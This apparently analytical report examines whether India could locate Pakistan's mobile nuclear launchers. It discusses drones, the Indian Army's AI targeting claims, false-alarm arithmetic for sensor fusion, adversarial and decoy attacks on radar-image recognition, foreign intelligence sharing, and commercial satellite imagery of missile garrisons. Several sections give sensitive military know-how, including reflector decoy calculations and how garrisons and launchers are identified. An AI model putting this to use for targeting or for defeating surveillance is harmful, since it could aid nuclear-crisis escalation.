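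The Indian Army's figure for Pakistani drones sent into India on the night of 7–8 May, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Indian Army shows captured Pakistani drone from Operation Sindoor*, roughly matches the estimate for the first big wave that Ladwig takes from the analyst Adrien Fontanellaz. The estimate of about 600 is for the following night. Many of the Pakistani drones were cheap, and India stopped many of the small ones with old anti-aircraft guns and jamming. A Heron several kilometres up would be out of reach of most such guns, but not of larger missiles. Deccan Herald reported that Fontanellaz conceded that the two sides' claims are hard to verify.

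These totals do not show whether a Heron could survive over a Pakistani missile base. A Harop only has to survive one trip, whereas a surveillance drone has to stay in the area for hours, flying at about 150 km/h. Pakistan's military spokesman claimed that one Heron was shot down, which India did not confirm, according to Army Recognition. ProPakistani's *Pakistan Army Shot Down Israeli Drone in Late Night Indian Attack* (2025) adds little evidence because it relies on a retired brigadier's remarks on television. Even a confirmed loss would be little help in estimating a Heron's odds of survival without figures for how many flew and where.

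According to the Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, no Indian or Pakistani aircraft entered the other country's airspace. This must refer to crewed aircraft, since the Harops did cross. India stopped flying crewed aircraft for two days after underestimating the range of Pakistan's air-to-air missiles. If fast jets with warning systems and decoys had to keep their distance, a Heron circling over Gujranwala would probably not have survived long while Pakistan's defences were intact.

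Large radar aircraft are vulnerable too. India's air chief said in August 2025 that an S-400 missile battery had shot down "one large aircraft", possibly a surveillance type, Janes reported. Pakistan denied losing any aircraft. India also assessed that its strikes had destroyed an Erieye early-warning aircraft and several drones on the ground, according to The Week. India has more room than Pakistan to base such aircraft far from the border, but losing even one of only three ISTAR jets would be a serious setback.

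### Why the drones might arrive too late

In peacetime, India cannot keep drones over Pakistani garrisons without violating Pakistan's airspace. In a crisis, Pakistan would put fighters on patrol and ready its air defences at about the same time as it sent out its missile trucks. India would therefore be most likely to lose its drones in the hours when it most needed to see which way the trucks went.

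India could attack Pakistan's air defences first, as it did in 2025. It began hitting radars on 8 May, which according to Ladwig gave its aircraft more freedom for the deep strikes of 10 May. But launcher crews can drive out of a garrison within hours, so drones that arrived two days later would be too late to see the launchers leave and would have to search the countryside for them.

Clary and Narang point out that protecting the sites could show India where they are, for example if Pakistan put a missile battery beside a secret warhead store or had fighters circle over empty desert. This is a real problem for hidden stores, but less so for garrisons such as Gujranwala, which outsiders have already identified. The risk is also smaller with a long-range battery, which can protect a store from many kilometres away.

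The ISTAR jets would avoid part of this problem because they could watch from Indian airspace before any fighting began. They would also give India its best chance of seeing trucks leave the eastern garrisons. Pakistan could respond by moving long-range missiles closer to the border to force the jets back, which would shorten their view into Pakistan by a kilometre for every kilometre they retreat.

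### Drones near the missile bases

To follow Pakistan's launchers from their garages, India would need its drones in place before the launchers left. Pakistan would therefore expect to see drones near its missile bases shortly before a disarming strike. But India might also send the same drones to look for air-defence radars or to check the damage from an earlier attack, and Pakistani radar operators could not tell which mission the drones were on.

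Arming the drones makes this worse. Ladwig writes that in 2025 unmanned aircraft made it harder to distinguish between reconnaissance, harassment and attack, and left less time for decisions. A Harop carries both a camera and an explosive charge. India's MQ-9Bs will come with Hellfire missiles and glide bombs, and the 87 Indian-made drones are also meant to be able to strike.

Some of India's drones came near sensitive places in 2025. Pakistan's military said the places where it had brought down Harop drones included Gujranwala, which has a missile garrison, and Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. India also attacked a radar at Pasrur, roughly 50 km from the Gujranwala garrison. India apparently wanted to clear the way for air strikes, and Ladwig found no evidence that it targeted nuclear weapons. But India would have to disable the same radars before it could keep surveillance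 drones over that garrison.

Pakistan can shoot down a drone without killing anyone, so the order is easy to give. It might also send its launchers out early, in case India destroyed them in their garages. That would put them on the roads, where moving-target radar works best, and India might mistake the movement for preparation to fire.

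## India's claims for artificial intelligence in the May 2025 strikes

If India watches Pakistan with more satellites, drones and radar jets, it will collect far more images and radio signals than its analysts can check by hand. The Indian Army says AI already helps it sort such material, and that in May 2025 this let it locate Pakistani targets with more than 94 per cent accuracy. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting, gave the figure to reporters in Delhi on 6 October 2025.

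### What Sahni told reporters

According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, the army showed the commander feeds from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors on a single screen. It combined them with a model of the battlefield built from 26 years of Pakistani radio emissions. The records included each frequency signature, the equipment's past movements and the unit it belonged to. Sahni said this let the army predict where along the border it would find a given piece of equipment, such as a gun or a "missile unit".

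The army used 23 applications to build its picture of the battlefield and assess damage after strikes, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. Sahni said there was a "human in the loop", and that a language model built for the military would be working in about six months.

Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) covers the same briefing but gives a lower figure, "over 90 per cent", for the narrower task of tracking Pakistan's sensors, their frequencies and the units they are with. All these accounts go back to one officer at one briefing, so they don't confirm each other. CLAWS, an army think tank, treats the operation as validating the army's AI plans, but it quotes Sahni too.

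### The named systems

| System | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| ECAS | Intercepted signals and 26 years of records | Which equipment is transmitting, its likely unit, and a ranking of threats |
| Project Sanjay | Reports from ground and aerial sensors | One surveillance picture, without duplicates |
| Trinetra | Sanjay's picture; other inputs undisclosed | A common operational picture for commanders |
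| Weather tool (Anuman) | Data from India's weather service | Winds up to 200 km inside enemy territory |

The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) is the system most relevant to finding launchers. Radars and radios differ in measurable ways, such as their frequency and the length and spacing of their pulses. Software can compare an intercepted signal with an archive to identify the likely type of equipment that sent it, and sometimes the individual set. If receivers in two places each measure the signal's direction, the transmitter should be where the two lines cross.

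The error in position grows with distance. If a receiver's bearing is off by one degree, the line misses the transmitter by:

- At 50 km: 50,000 × tan 1° ≈ 870 m.
- At 300 km: 300,000 × tan 1° ≈ 5.2 km.

Radio interception is therefore most useful near the border, and even there India would usually need a camera or an imaging radar to get coordinates accurate enough for a conventional missile. If a radar image gives a truck's position to within about 50 m, adding a radio fix with an error of 870 m, weighted for its poor accuracy, improves the position by less than 10 cm. But the radio signal may reveal that the truck belongs to a missile unit, which the image might not show.

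Project Sanjay links the army's battlefield sensors. It checks their reports, removes duplicates and merges the rest, according to *Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh flags-off 'SANJAY'* (2025), on Rajnath Singh's website. If a drone and a ground radar both report a vehicle at the same place and time, headquarters should see only one vehicle. The army planned to issue Sanjay to its brigades, divisions and corps between March and October 2025, so the rollout was only about two months old on 7 May.

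The army has disclosed less about Trinetra. The Statesman reports that it worked with Sanjay to provide a common operational picture, which usually means a map of both sides' forces. Asianet Newsable's *How AI Helped the Indian Army Achieve Over 94% Accuracy* (2025) calls the weather tool Anuman. It forecasts 48 hours ahead according to ThePrint, or 72 according to Rediff. Wind pushes shells and rockets off course, so a forecast helps gunners aim at a target they have already found.

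All this probably came together less smoothly than Sahni's single screen implies. In *Operation Sindoor*, a paper for the military think tank CENJOWS, Vasudeva and Sahgal credit AI-driven data fusion with finding targets in real time, but they also write that joint operations "lacked seamless data sharing", which slowed the response. Vasudeva is a former senior official at DRDO, and the paper otherwise praises Indian technology throughout, which gives the admission some credibility. The Statesman reported that Sahni also said the army was developing a unified AI platform to replace "fragmented systems".

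### Did the military language model arrive?

Sahni's six months ended in April 2026. By early December there was no clear public sign that the model had passed its tests and entered service, although the army had shown some related products.

In November 2025 the defence minister launched Project Ekam, a platform that can host open-source and Indian AI models and adapt them to military terms and doctrine, according to *Sashakt, Surakshit and Viksit Bharat goal aimed at building a nation* (2025), on Rajnath Singh's website. The army showed Ekam again in February 2026, and Daily Excelsior's *Indian Army showcases Indigenous AI arsenal at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes it as a service with no connection to outside networks that offers chat, translation, summaries and document search. Vision IAS's *AI widely used in Op Sindoor, military LLM to be ready* (2025) also mentions a military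 generative AI called Jigyasa. Either project could include the model Sahni promised, but the army has not explained how they are related.

Sarvam, an Indian AI company, announced on 27 October 2026 that it would build AI applications for India's three armed services. The planned work includes target acquisition and data fusion, with humans overseeing operational decisions, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). Sarvam will use its own language models, along with systems for analysing maps and images. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it is better evidence of the capabilities India wants than of those it already has.

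A language model's most obvious uses are translating intercepted messages, summarising reports and answering analysts' questions. These would save time in a crisis, but finding a truck in a radar image also requires software trained on radar images.

### What 94 per cent could mean

The army has not published a definition of accuracy, a description of a test or any error rates. Sahni may have meant that the software matched 94 per cent of intercepted signals to the right equipment, or that the army found Pakistani units at 94 per cent of the places the software predicted. In the second case, the figure depends on how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. An error of 100 m might be small enough for artillery, but an error of 5 km would only give a drone an area to search. To check the predictions, the army would also have needed another way to locate the Pakistani guns.

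Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare. If one truck in a thousand is a missile launcher, software that labels every truck as ordinary finds no launchers but is still 99.9 per cent accurate.

Sahni was also describing an easier problem than finding nuclear launchers. Guns near the border are within range of many Indian sensors, and India has had 26 years to learn where their units usually deploy. The "missile unit" he mentioned could have been an air-defence battery, which India could detect by its radar emissions. An archive of old signals is not much help in finding a Shaheen-II crew that stays off the radio and drives to a place it has never used before. The Nasr is the nuclear-capable missile closest to Sahni's case, because its short range means it must deploy near the border, but Sahni did not claim to have located any nuclear launchers.

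India's best-known strikes that month did not test the claim either. The targets that Vasudeva and Sahgal list are militant sites and air bases, which don't move. India could have found them on old satellite images without AI.

### Two hundred launchers among 200,000 trucks

Suppose India's software could recognise nuclear launchers anywhere in Pakistan, correctly classifying 94 per cent of launchers and 94 per cent of ordinary trucks. Suppose also that Pakistan had 200 launchers among 200,000 trucks of similar size. Both vehicle counts are illustrative, and 200 is well above SIPRI's count of 126 land-based launchers.

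- Launchers flagged: 0.94 × 200 = 188.
- Ordinary trucks flagged: 0.06 × 199,800 ≈ 11,990.
- Share of alerts that are real: 188 ÷ (188 + 11,990) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

India could not fire missiles at all 12,000 flagged trucks, and even if it did, it would still miss 12 launchers. Having analysts check the alerts first would also be difficult. At one minute per alert, a team of 20 would take about ten hours, and by then many of the trucks would have moved.

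Alerts from other sensors quickly raise the odds that a given truck is a launcher, which start at 200 to 199,800, or 1 to 999. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, each alert multiplies the odds by 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 15.7. Three alerts for the same truck, such as from a photograph, a radar image and an intercepted radio signal, raise the odds to about 3,850 to 999, or nearly four to one.

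| Rule for flagging a truck | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Ordinary trucks flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 188 | 12 | 11,990 | 1.5% |
| Two sensors, both agree | 177 | 23 | 720 | 20% |
| Three sensors, all agree | 166 | 34 | 43 | 79% |
| Three sensors, any two agree | 198 | 2 | 2,070 | 9% |

An army hunting for artillery would accept missing 34 of 200 guns if 79 per cent of its alerts were real, but 34 surviving launchers would be a catastrophe for a country trying to disarm Pakistan. If India flagged every truck that two of the three sensors identified as a launcher, it would miss only two launchers but would have to rule out more than 2,000 ordinary trucks.

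Real sensors also make some of the same mistakes. A long fuel tanker can look like a launcher in both a photograph and a radar image, and it might use a military radio too. Suppose a tenth of the ordinary trucks that the first sensor misidentifies are also misidentified by both of the others. Requiring all three sensors to agree would leave about 1,240 false alerts instead of 43, and only 12 per cent of alerts would be real.

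Knowing where to look helps India more than a small gain in accuracy would. Suppose 200 large trucks are on the roads just outside a missile garrison, and 20 are launchers. The same software, with one sensor, would flag about 19 launchers and 11 other trucks, so nearly two alerts in three would be real. AI is therefore most useful to India before the launchers leave or soon afterwards, and its alerts become less reliable as they spread into ordinary traffic.

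### Recognising vehicles in radar images

Engineers train recognition software on labelled pictures of vehicles. This is harder with radar than with photographs, because the bright spots in a radar image come from corners and flat surfaces that face the radar. When a truck turns a few degrees, some spots fade and others appear.

Published accuracy figures for recognising vehicles in radar images can be misleading. Since the 1990s, researchers have relied heavily on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles. Neural networks correctly identify more than 99 per cent of the vehicles in its standard ten-type test, but the training and test images show the same types of vehicle on similar ground and from nearly the same downward angle (17 degrees for training and 15 for testing). Chinese researchers have found that the networks partly rely on the background in these images,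 which would not help them identify vehicles on a different road.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), by Liu, Li and colleagues, introduced more than 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types in varied settings, about ten times as many as MSTAR has, to make the test more realistic. Recognition was less accurate in settings or at viewing angles that the software's training had not covered. India would face the same difficulty with a Pakistani launcher under a net, beside a wall or on a mountain road.

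India also presumably has few radar images of Pakistani launchers in the open. *SARATR-X* (2025), by Li, Yang and colleagues, describes a way to teach a network to recognise particular vehicles with fewer labelled images. The researchers first trained the network on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images, hiding parts of each image for it to reconstruct. India could do something similar with its own satellite images and add simulated pictures of Pakistani trucks. It would still have to check the results against real launchers, which Pakistan has good reason to hide.

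### Fooling the software

A decoy for radar can be very cheap. Three metal triangles that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box, send a radar pulse straight back to where it came from. The strength of the echo, expressed as an area, is 4πa⁴ ÷ 3λ², where a is the length of the inner edges and λ is the wavelength. With edges of half a metre and 3 cm waves:

4π × 0.5⁴ ÷ (3 × 0.03²) ≈ 290 square metres.

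The textbook radar cross-section of a pickup truck is about 200 square metres, so a reflector that one soldier can carry may return a stronger echo than a vehicle. In a sharp radar image, a reflector appears as one bright point, while a launcher appears as a pattern of points about 15 m long. A convincing decoy therefore needs several reflectors in the right places or a metal frame of the right shape.

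Reflectors can also disguise a real vehicle. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), Ye, Kannan and colleagues calculated where to add reflectors to a vehicle so that a neural network would mistake it for another type. They considered only positions on the vehicle itself, which a crew could in principle copy. But they altered radar images by computer and did not attach reflectors to real vehicles. A Pakistani crew would also have to guess which software India used and which direction the satellite would look from.

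India can respond by training its software on disguised vehicles and by comparing radar images with photographs. A plain reflector would not fool a camera in daylight. A full-size dummy launcher might fool every sensor, especially if soldiers parked it beside real support vehicles and a working radio. If Pakistan added 200 such dummies to the earlier example, and they triggered all three sensors as often as real launchers did, the share of alerts caused by real launchers would fall from 79 to 44 per cent.

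### India's position on AI and nuclear weapons

Indian officials have said little about AI and nuclear weapons. In 2018, a defence ministry task force listed nuclear warfare among the possible uses of AI but gave no details, according to Saalman's survey for SIPRI, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). The ministry's long 2022 report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman also describes a "concerted refusal" by Indian envoys to the UN to discuss the subject, though the interviews she cites date from 2018.

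The most direct evidence of AI in India's nuclear forces comes from missile production. In February 2025 the head of a DRDO missile laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline manufacturing, including for the Agni and Prithvi missiles. This might help India build missiles faster, but it does not involve finding targets. Saalman concludes that India's work on military AI is not strongly tied to nuclear weapons, though some of it could have nuclear uses later.

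India has been more open about autonomous weapons in general. In a paper for UN talks, dated six days after the May 2025 fighting ended, it called human judgement and oversight "essential" and wanted any new rules to exempt uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use under human supervision. It defined full autonomy as identifying, selecting and engaging targets with no human in the loop. By that definition, the army's targeting tools are not fully autonomous weapons, because an officer still decides whether to fire.

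India did not endorse the declarations from international summits on military AI in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 declaration emphasised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. India moved closer to that position in October 2026, when its representative told the UN that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

That commitment covers the decision to launch, but India has not said what part software may play in finding nuclear targets or in estimating how many launchers an attack would miss. An Indian prime minister could keep full control of the launch order and still base it on a list of targets that nobody had time to check.

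## Intelligence from abroad: the United States and China

India can look to the United States for help in finding Pakistan's launchers, and Pakistan can look to China for warning of an attack. The United States has far more surveillance satellites than India and has agreed to share map data with it. China has a similar lead over Pakistan and launches most of Pakistan's satellites. Much is known about these arrangements, but very little about what intelligence either power passes on in a crisis.

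### What the 2020 agreement with Washington covers

On 27 October 2020, after more than a decade of negotiation, India and the United States signed the Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA). It links India's defence ministry with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency. The two can exchange maps, sea and air charts, data on gravity and the Earth's magnetic field, and commercial and other unclassified images, according to ThePrint's *The 3 foundational agreements with US*. They can also share classified satellite and sensor data, with safeguards to keep it from third parties. An Indian defence official told Defense News (2020) that BECA would help make India's drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles more accurate.

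India probably can't count on receiving American mapping in real time under BECA, although The Tribune reported that it would. Rosen and Jackson (2017), in *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, describe such deals as umbrella agreements. These almost always specify that neither side has to make any particular transfer, and officials settle each exchange separately. The United States already had similar agreements with 57 countries. Rosen and Jackson wrote before India signed and worked from South Korea's 2010 agreement, so India's terms could differ. If they don't, BECA allows the United States to give India a picture of a Pakistani garrison but doesn't require it to.

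A live feed of positions would more likely come under COMCASA, a 2018 agreement on secure communications. Agreements of this type let the United States release surveillance data, including the feeds behind a shared map of forces. Rosen and Jackson found that the United States can also tailor these feeds, so India and Pakistan could both use an American system without seeing each other's information. Washington could therefore send India the positions of Chinese ships and leave out everything in Pakistan.

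### Why missiles need maps and gravity data

A satellite photograph taken at a slant gives accurate coordinates only if the software uses the correct ground height. An error in height shifts the target's calculated position sideways by that error multiplied by the tangent of the camera's angle from the vertical. With a height error of 30 m and an angle of 30°, the shift is 30 × tan 30° ≈ 17 m.

Some cruise missiles also use elevation maps to navigate. A radar tracks the height of the ground below, and a computer matches the rise and fall to a stored map. This still works if the enemy jams satellite navigation.

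Ballistic missiles need gravity data because their accelerometers measure the push of the motor and the drag of the air, but not gravity. The guidance computer has to add gravity from a stored model. Gravity varies slightly with mountains and dense rock, so the model can be wrong. If it were wrong by 0.0005 m/s² in a sideways direction, about one part in 20,000 of normal gravity, throughout a 350-second flight, the missile would miss by ½ × 0.0005 × 350² ≈ 31 m. This is a high estimate, because such irregularities weaken with height and change along the path, and satellite navigation can correct some of the error.

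A miss of 31 m hardly matters for a nuclear warhead aimed at a garrison, but a conventional warhead with the same error could miss a tunnel entrance or a launcher garage. BECA's maps and gravity data are therefore most useful for conventional strikes on fixed targets, and they can't show where a truck has gone. However, India would keep the maps already loaded into its missiles even if Washington refused to provide new images in a crisis.

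### The 2022 clash with China

The best-known report of American intelligence helping Indian forces concerns a clash with China in December 2022, when Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stun weapons in the Tawang sector of Arunachal Pradesh, in India's far north-east. US News later reported that the United States had given India real-time details of Chinese positions and strength. According to The Defense Post's *US Intelligence Helped India Repel Chinese Border Incursion in 2022*, India used the intelligence to move troops and block hundreds of Chinese soldiers. A source familiar with an intelligence review of the clash told US News that the Indian forces "were waiting", according to Fox News.

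When asked about the story, White House spokesman John Kirby replied "No, I can't confirm that", according to Udayavani's *'Can't confirm that'* (2023). All these accounts are based on one news report.

Even if the report is right, it is weak evidence that the United States could or would help India track Pakistan's missiles. The United States had its own reasons to help India defend its border with China. Hundreds of soldiers approaching a known stretch of border are also much easier to follow than missile trucks scattered across a country.

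No comparable report has emerged of the United States giving India targets in Pakistan in May 2025. Israel's known contribution is equipment, such as the Heron and Harop drones. According to The Wire, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, said in August 2026 that staff from Israeli manufacturers could have been in India supporting their equipment, as could Russian and French staff. He was talking about maintenance, so his remark isn't evidence that Israel supplied images or coordinates.

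### Would Washington help a disarming strike?

The United States probably would not give India intelligence for a disarming strike, because it would be helping to start a war that could end in Pakistani nuclear retaliation. In May 2025 it pressed India and Pakistan to stop fighting. Since then it has drawn closer to Pakistan. The White House hosted Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, and Pakistan became the central mediator in the initial ceasefire between the United States and Iran, according to The Wire. That ceasefire has since weakened badly, so Pakistan's value as a mediator may not last, but the risk of nuclear war would still give Washington a reason to refuse.

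India would also get little help without revealing its plan. A request for the latest position of every Pakistani launcher would be hard to explain as anything but preparation for a disarming strike, and American officials could then warn Pakistan or press India to stop. If India kept quiet and relied on an existing feed, Washington could cut off the feed midway. Indian officers already dislike this kind of dependence. In February 2024 Chauhan said the armed forces could not keep relying on foreign satellites for positioning, navigation and timing, Arthur reported.

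Washington might decide differently if it believed that Pakistan was about to launch, or that militants had seized a warhead. There is no public evidence of an arrangement with India for either case. But Pakistan would not know about a secret one, and BECA's provision for classified data gives Pakistani planners reason to worry.

### "Live inputs" from China

Indian claims about Chinese help began soon after the fighting. In May 2025 Ashok Kumar, who heads the defence ministry think tank CENJOWS, told Bloomberg's Sen and Strumpf that China had helped Pakistan reorganise its radars and air defences to detect Indian deployments. He also said China helped Pakistan adjust its satellite coverage of India in the 15 days between the massacre of tourists on 22 April and the start of hostilities.

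On 4 July, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of India's army, made the stronger claim that Pakistan was "getting live inputs … from China", in The Wire's transcription. He based this on telephone talks between the two countries' directors general of military operations during the fighting. In these talks, he said, Pakistan told India it knew that an important "vector", meaning a missile or other delivery system, was primed, and asked India to pull it back.

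Pakistan's remark suggests that it knew something about Indian deployments, but doesn't show how. A Pakistani listening post or an agent near an Indian base could have reported the same movement. Pakistan could also have bought satellite images, or bluffed.

China and Pakistan both responded to the claim on 7 July. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, neither confirmed nor denied it. She said she was "not familiar with the specifics" and that defence cooperation with Pakistan was normal and "does not target any third party", according to Telangana Today's *Indian Army's Deputy Chief's 'live-lab' jibe* (2025). Munir denied the claim, calling talk of outside support "irresponsible and factually incorrect", as Asia News Network's *Pakistan army chief dismisses 'factually incorrect' claims of external input* (2025) reported. In May 2026, however, Chinese state television broadcast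 accounts of Chinese aircraft engineers who had supported Pakistan's air force on site during the conflict.

Chauhan gave the most careful Indian assessment in August 2026, after he had left office. He treated the engineers as routine contract support and pointed out that anyone can buy satellite images. China might also have sent targeting data over secure links, but he called that "speculation" because India had no way of knowing. The army had told him that Pakistan found out whenever India moved a couple of units such as BrahMos batteries, but he could not tell whether it did so through satellites or spies.

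Chauhan also said that Pakistani briefings placed an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its real position. A carrier sailing at 25 knots covers that distance in four to eight hours, so Pakistan may have been using an old sighting. If China was supplying live information, that information apparently did not include the carrier's position.

Both generals had reasons to give the accounts they did. Singh was responsible for equipping the army and was speaking to an industry audience about what it lacked. Chauhan spoke less than a month before a summit in India that China's president was expected to attend. Still, Chauhan's account fits the public evidence better, because nothing published traces Pakistan's information to a Chinese satellite.

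China very probably monitored the clash, regardless of what intelligence it passed on to Pakistan. Pakistan was using Chinese weapons against Western and Russian ones, and an analyst quoted by the Belfer Center called the clash a "rare opportunity" for Chinese intelligence.

### Pakistan's six new satellites

Pakistan launched six Earth-observation satellites between January 2025 and April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Pakistan launches six surveillance satellites in 16 months, expands space-based monitoring* (2026) notes that the launches began before the April 2025 attack, so Pakistan had planned at least some of them before the crisis. Six is nearly as many as the country had launched in its history, according to The Week's *Built to watch India?* (2026). Pakistan says the satellites are for farming and disaster relief, but they can also photograph troops and bases.

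HS-1 is Pakistan's first hyperspectral satellite, a type that can detect camouflage. India tried to put one into orbit in January 2026 but failed. PRSC-EO3 flies in a tilted orbit that concentrates its passes on Pakistan, northern India and Kashmir. A satellite whose orbit is tilted 40 degrees to the equator, for example, spends about 17 per cent of its time between 24 and 37 degrees north, roughly the latitudes of Pakistan, compared with about 7 per cent for one in a near-polar orbit.

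The Week's analyst thinks that the Pakistani and Chinese satellites together allow nearly real-time observation of India. Pakistan could not manage that alone. The Pentagon counted more than 290 Chinese surveillance satellites in 2023, Arthur reported. If each satellite gets two usable looks a day at an Indian missile base, the average gaps are:

- Pakistan's six new satellites: 24 ÷ (6 × 2) = 2 hours.
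- 70 Chinese satellites, about a quarter of that fleet: 24 ÷ (70 × 2) ≈ 0.17 hours, or 10 minutes.

The real gaps would be uneven, as with India's satellites, but the comparison shows why Chinese data would matter much more to Pakistan than its own launches do.

### BeiDou and the launch point

BeiDou is China's satellite navigation system, equivalent to the American GPS. Anyone can use its open signals, but only users China approves can use its encrypted ones, which are harder to fake. Pravin Sawhney, a defence analyst and former Indian officer, argued just after the 2025 fighting that Chinese information systems, including BeiDou, had given Pakistan its advantage (China-Global South Project, *Chinese Information Warfare Tech Gave Pakistan the Advantage*, 2025). This is one commentator's early judgement, and it does not establish which Pakistani weapons used BeiDou or how much it helped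 them.

Satellite navigation matters for Pakistan's nuclear missiles before launch as well as in flight. If a ballistic missile starts 500 m from where its computer places it, and nothing corrects the error, it will land about 500 m off target. Crews without satellite navigation are most accurate at launch points surveyed in advance, some of which India might discover. Satellite navigation lets them fix their position on almost any firm stretch of road, so India has to search a larger area. China's BeiDou system gives them an alternative if the United States restricts GPS.

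India has its own regional navigation system, NavIC, but the Indian Space Association acknowledged in an interview with the defence magazine Defstrat that India had not adopted it for all its missiles and other uses. The association also thought that the number of working satellites must have affected coverage during the 2025 operation.

On 27 November 2026 Chauhan's successor, General Raja Subramani, warned that whatever China has in surveillance, positioning, navigation and timing "will be available to the Pakistanis", according to webindia123. He expected Turkey to help Pakistan's space programme too. Prokerala's *Pakistan-China-Turkey space axis raises new security challenges for India* (2026) gives a weaker version of the warning, that Pakistan "could potentially" use Chinese capabilities. The two generals don't contradict each other, because Subramani was telling planners what to assume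 in the next war and Chauhan was saying what India could prove about the last one.

### Warning for Pakistan and worries for both

Foreign intelligence is more useful to Pakistan in detecting an attack than to India in carrying one out. India would need the positions of nearly all Pakistan's launchers, no more than minutes old. Pakistan would only need to notice a change, such as Indian missile batteries leaving their bases, and could then order its own launchers out of their garages. China would also find it easier to give such a warning than the United States would to supply targets, because a warning would help preserve Pakistan's arsenal rather than destroy it.

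India could reduce the warning by moving less, since a BrahMos with an 800 km range would not have to be launched from near the border. But India would still have to prepare aircraft, drones and air defences for Pakistan's response, and some of those preparations would be visible to satellites.

Warnings can also mislead. India moved BrahMos batteries in 2025 for a conventional campaign, but similar movements could come before a disarming strike. In Singh's account, Pakistan responded by asking India to pull the weapon back, which is about the safest way to use such information. In a worse crisis, Pakistan might instead send out its nuclear launchers and fit them with warheads.

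The same satellites make India's own nuclear missiles easier to watch. India is far less exposed than Pakistan because it has about four times as much land to hide launchers in, and it also has submarines. But if India doubted that its truck-mounted launchers were safe, it might keep more warheads at sea or in sealed canisters, which would give Pakistan less warning of an Indian launch.

Neither India nor Pakistan can check what intelligence the other is receiving. If Indian planners assume that China will warn Pakistan, a disarming strike looks less likely to work, which is a reason for restraint. If Pakistani planners assume that the United States is tracking their launchers for India, they have a reason to disperse them sooner and keep them readier to fire, even if Washington is sending India nothing.

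## Commercial satellite images and public analysis in a crisis

Private companies as well as governments now photograph Pakistan's missile bases from orbit. The companies sell their images, and journalists, researchers and hobbyists use them to check what India and Pakistan say about each other.

### What anyone can buy

The American company Maxar sells images with pixels of 15 to 30 cm, at prices from ₹3 lakh (about $3,500), according to ThePrint's *Orders for Pahalgam satellite images from US firm peaked*. The 15 cm version is a 30 cm picture sharpened by software, so it shows less detail than an image captured at 15 cm would. A head seen from above is only one or two pixels wide in these images, so they can't provide facial profiles of people in the street, though a defence expert told ThePrint that some satellite images can.

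Customers can buy an archived image or order a new one, which is called tasking. Maxar also lists radar images and a rapid-access service. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, photographs most of the world's land about once a day with 3 m pixels. These images are too coarse to identify a launcher, but they can show roughly when a new building appeared. Planet also sells sharper images of chosen places.

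Commercial satellite images can reach the public quickly after a strike. India struck Pakistani air bases early on 10 May 2025, and by the next day an Indian company's satellite image of a damaged hangar at Bholari was on social media, as The War Zone's *Claims Swirl As India And Pakistan Assess Results Of Latest Conflict* shows.

At Maxar's starting price, one picture a day of each of six missile garrisons would cost:

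- Per day: 6 × ₹3 lakh = ₹18 lakh, or about $21,000.
- Per year: $21,000 × 365 ≈ $7.7 million.

That is about an eighth of the average cost of one of India's planned SBS-III satellites, though new pictures usually cost more than the starting price. The buyer would still see each garrison only once a day.

### How analysts recognise a missile base

The best public map of Pakistan's missile garrisons began with commercial satellite images. In 2016, the Federation of American Scientists' *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* described five garrisons. Martin Bulla, a German hobbyist, was the first to point out the one at Akro to the paper's author.

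Analysts look for a fenced area set apart from the main garrison, with a row of long garages, a hall for loading missiles and an earth-covered weapons bunker. The size of the garages helps analysts work out which missile is based there. Those at Sargodha are nearly twice as big as a short-range launcher needs, so they probably suit the Ghauri or the Shaheen-II. Akro's six garages seem to have room for 12 launchers.

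If a truck is parked outside, analysts count its axles.

| Axles | Missiles |
|---|---|
| 4 | Nasr, Abdali, Ghaznavi, Shaheen-I |
| 5 | Babur |
| 6 | Shaheen-II |
| 8 | Shaheen-III, Ababeel |

Analysts can check their measurements against trucks at the factory near Fateh Jang, west of Islamabad, where Pakistan assembles its launchers. In one early image of the missile complex there, the Federation of American Scientists counted 11 six-axle vehicles in or near two garages.

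Old satellite images help analysts study tunnels and bunkers, because builders often dig an open pit and cover it later. A facility under the garages at Akro has two star-shaped sections along a corridor, a layout that a satellite could have photographed only before the roof went on. Khuzdar appears to have a similar facility. The Centre for Air Power Studies, a Delhi think tank, counts at least 22 hardened underground sites in Pakistan, most of them around air bases.

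None of this analysis shows where the warheads are. The trucks at Gujranwala strongly resemble Nasr launchers, but the Federation warned that they might be ordinary rocket launchers. In 2016 it also called a possible base near Dera Ghazi Khan "not yet convincing", though by 2025 Kristensen and colleagues could point to Shaheen-II launcher trucks there. They say their greatest difficulty is the lack of reliable data to check the images against, especially on whether a base has a nuclear role.

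### Balakot, 2019

On 26 February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in northern Pakistan. India said it had killed a large number of fighters. Reuters then obtained a Planet Labs satellite image from 4 March with details as small as 72 cm. It showed at least six buildings of a religious school still standing on the site (The Japan Times, 2019).

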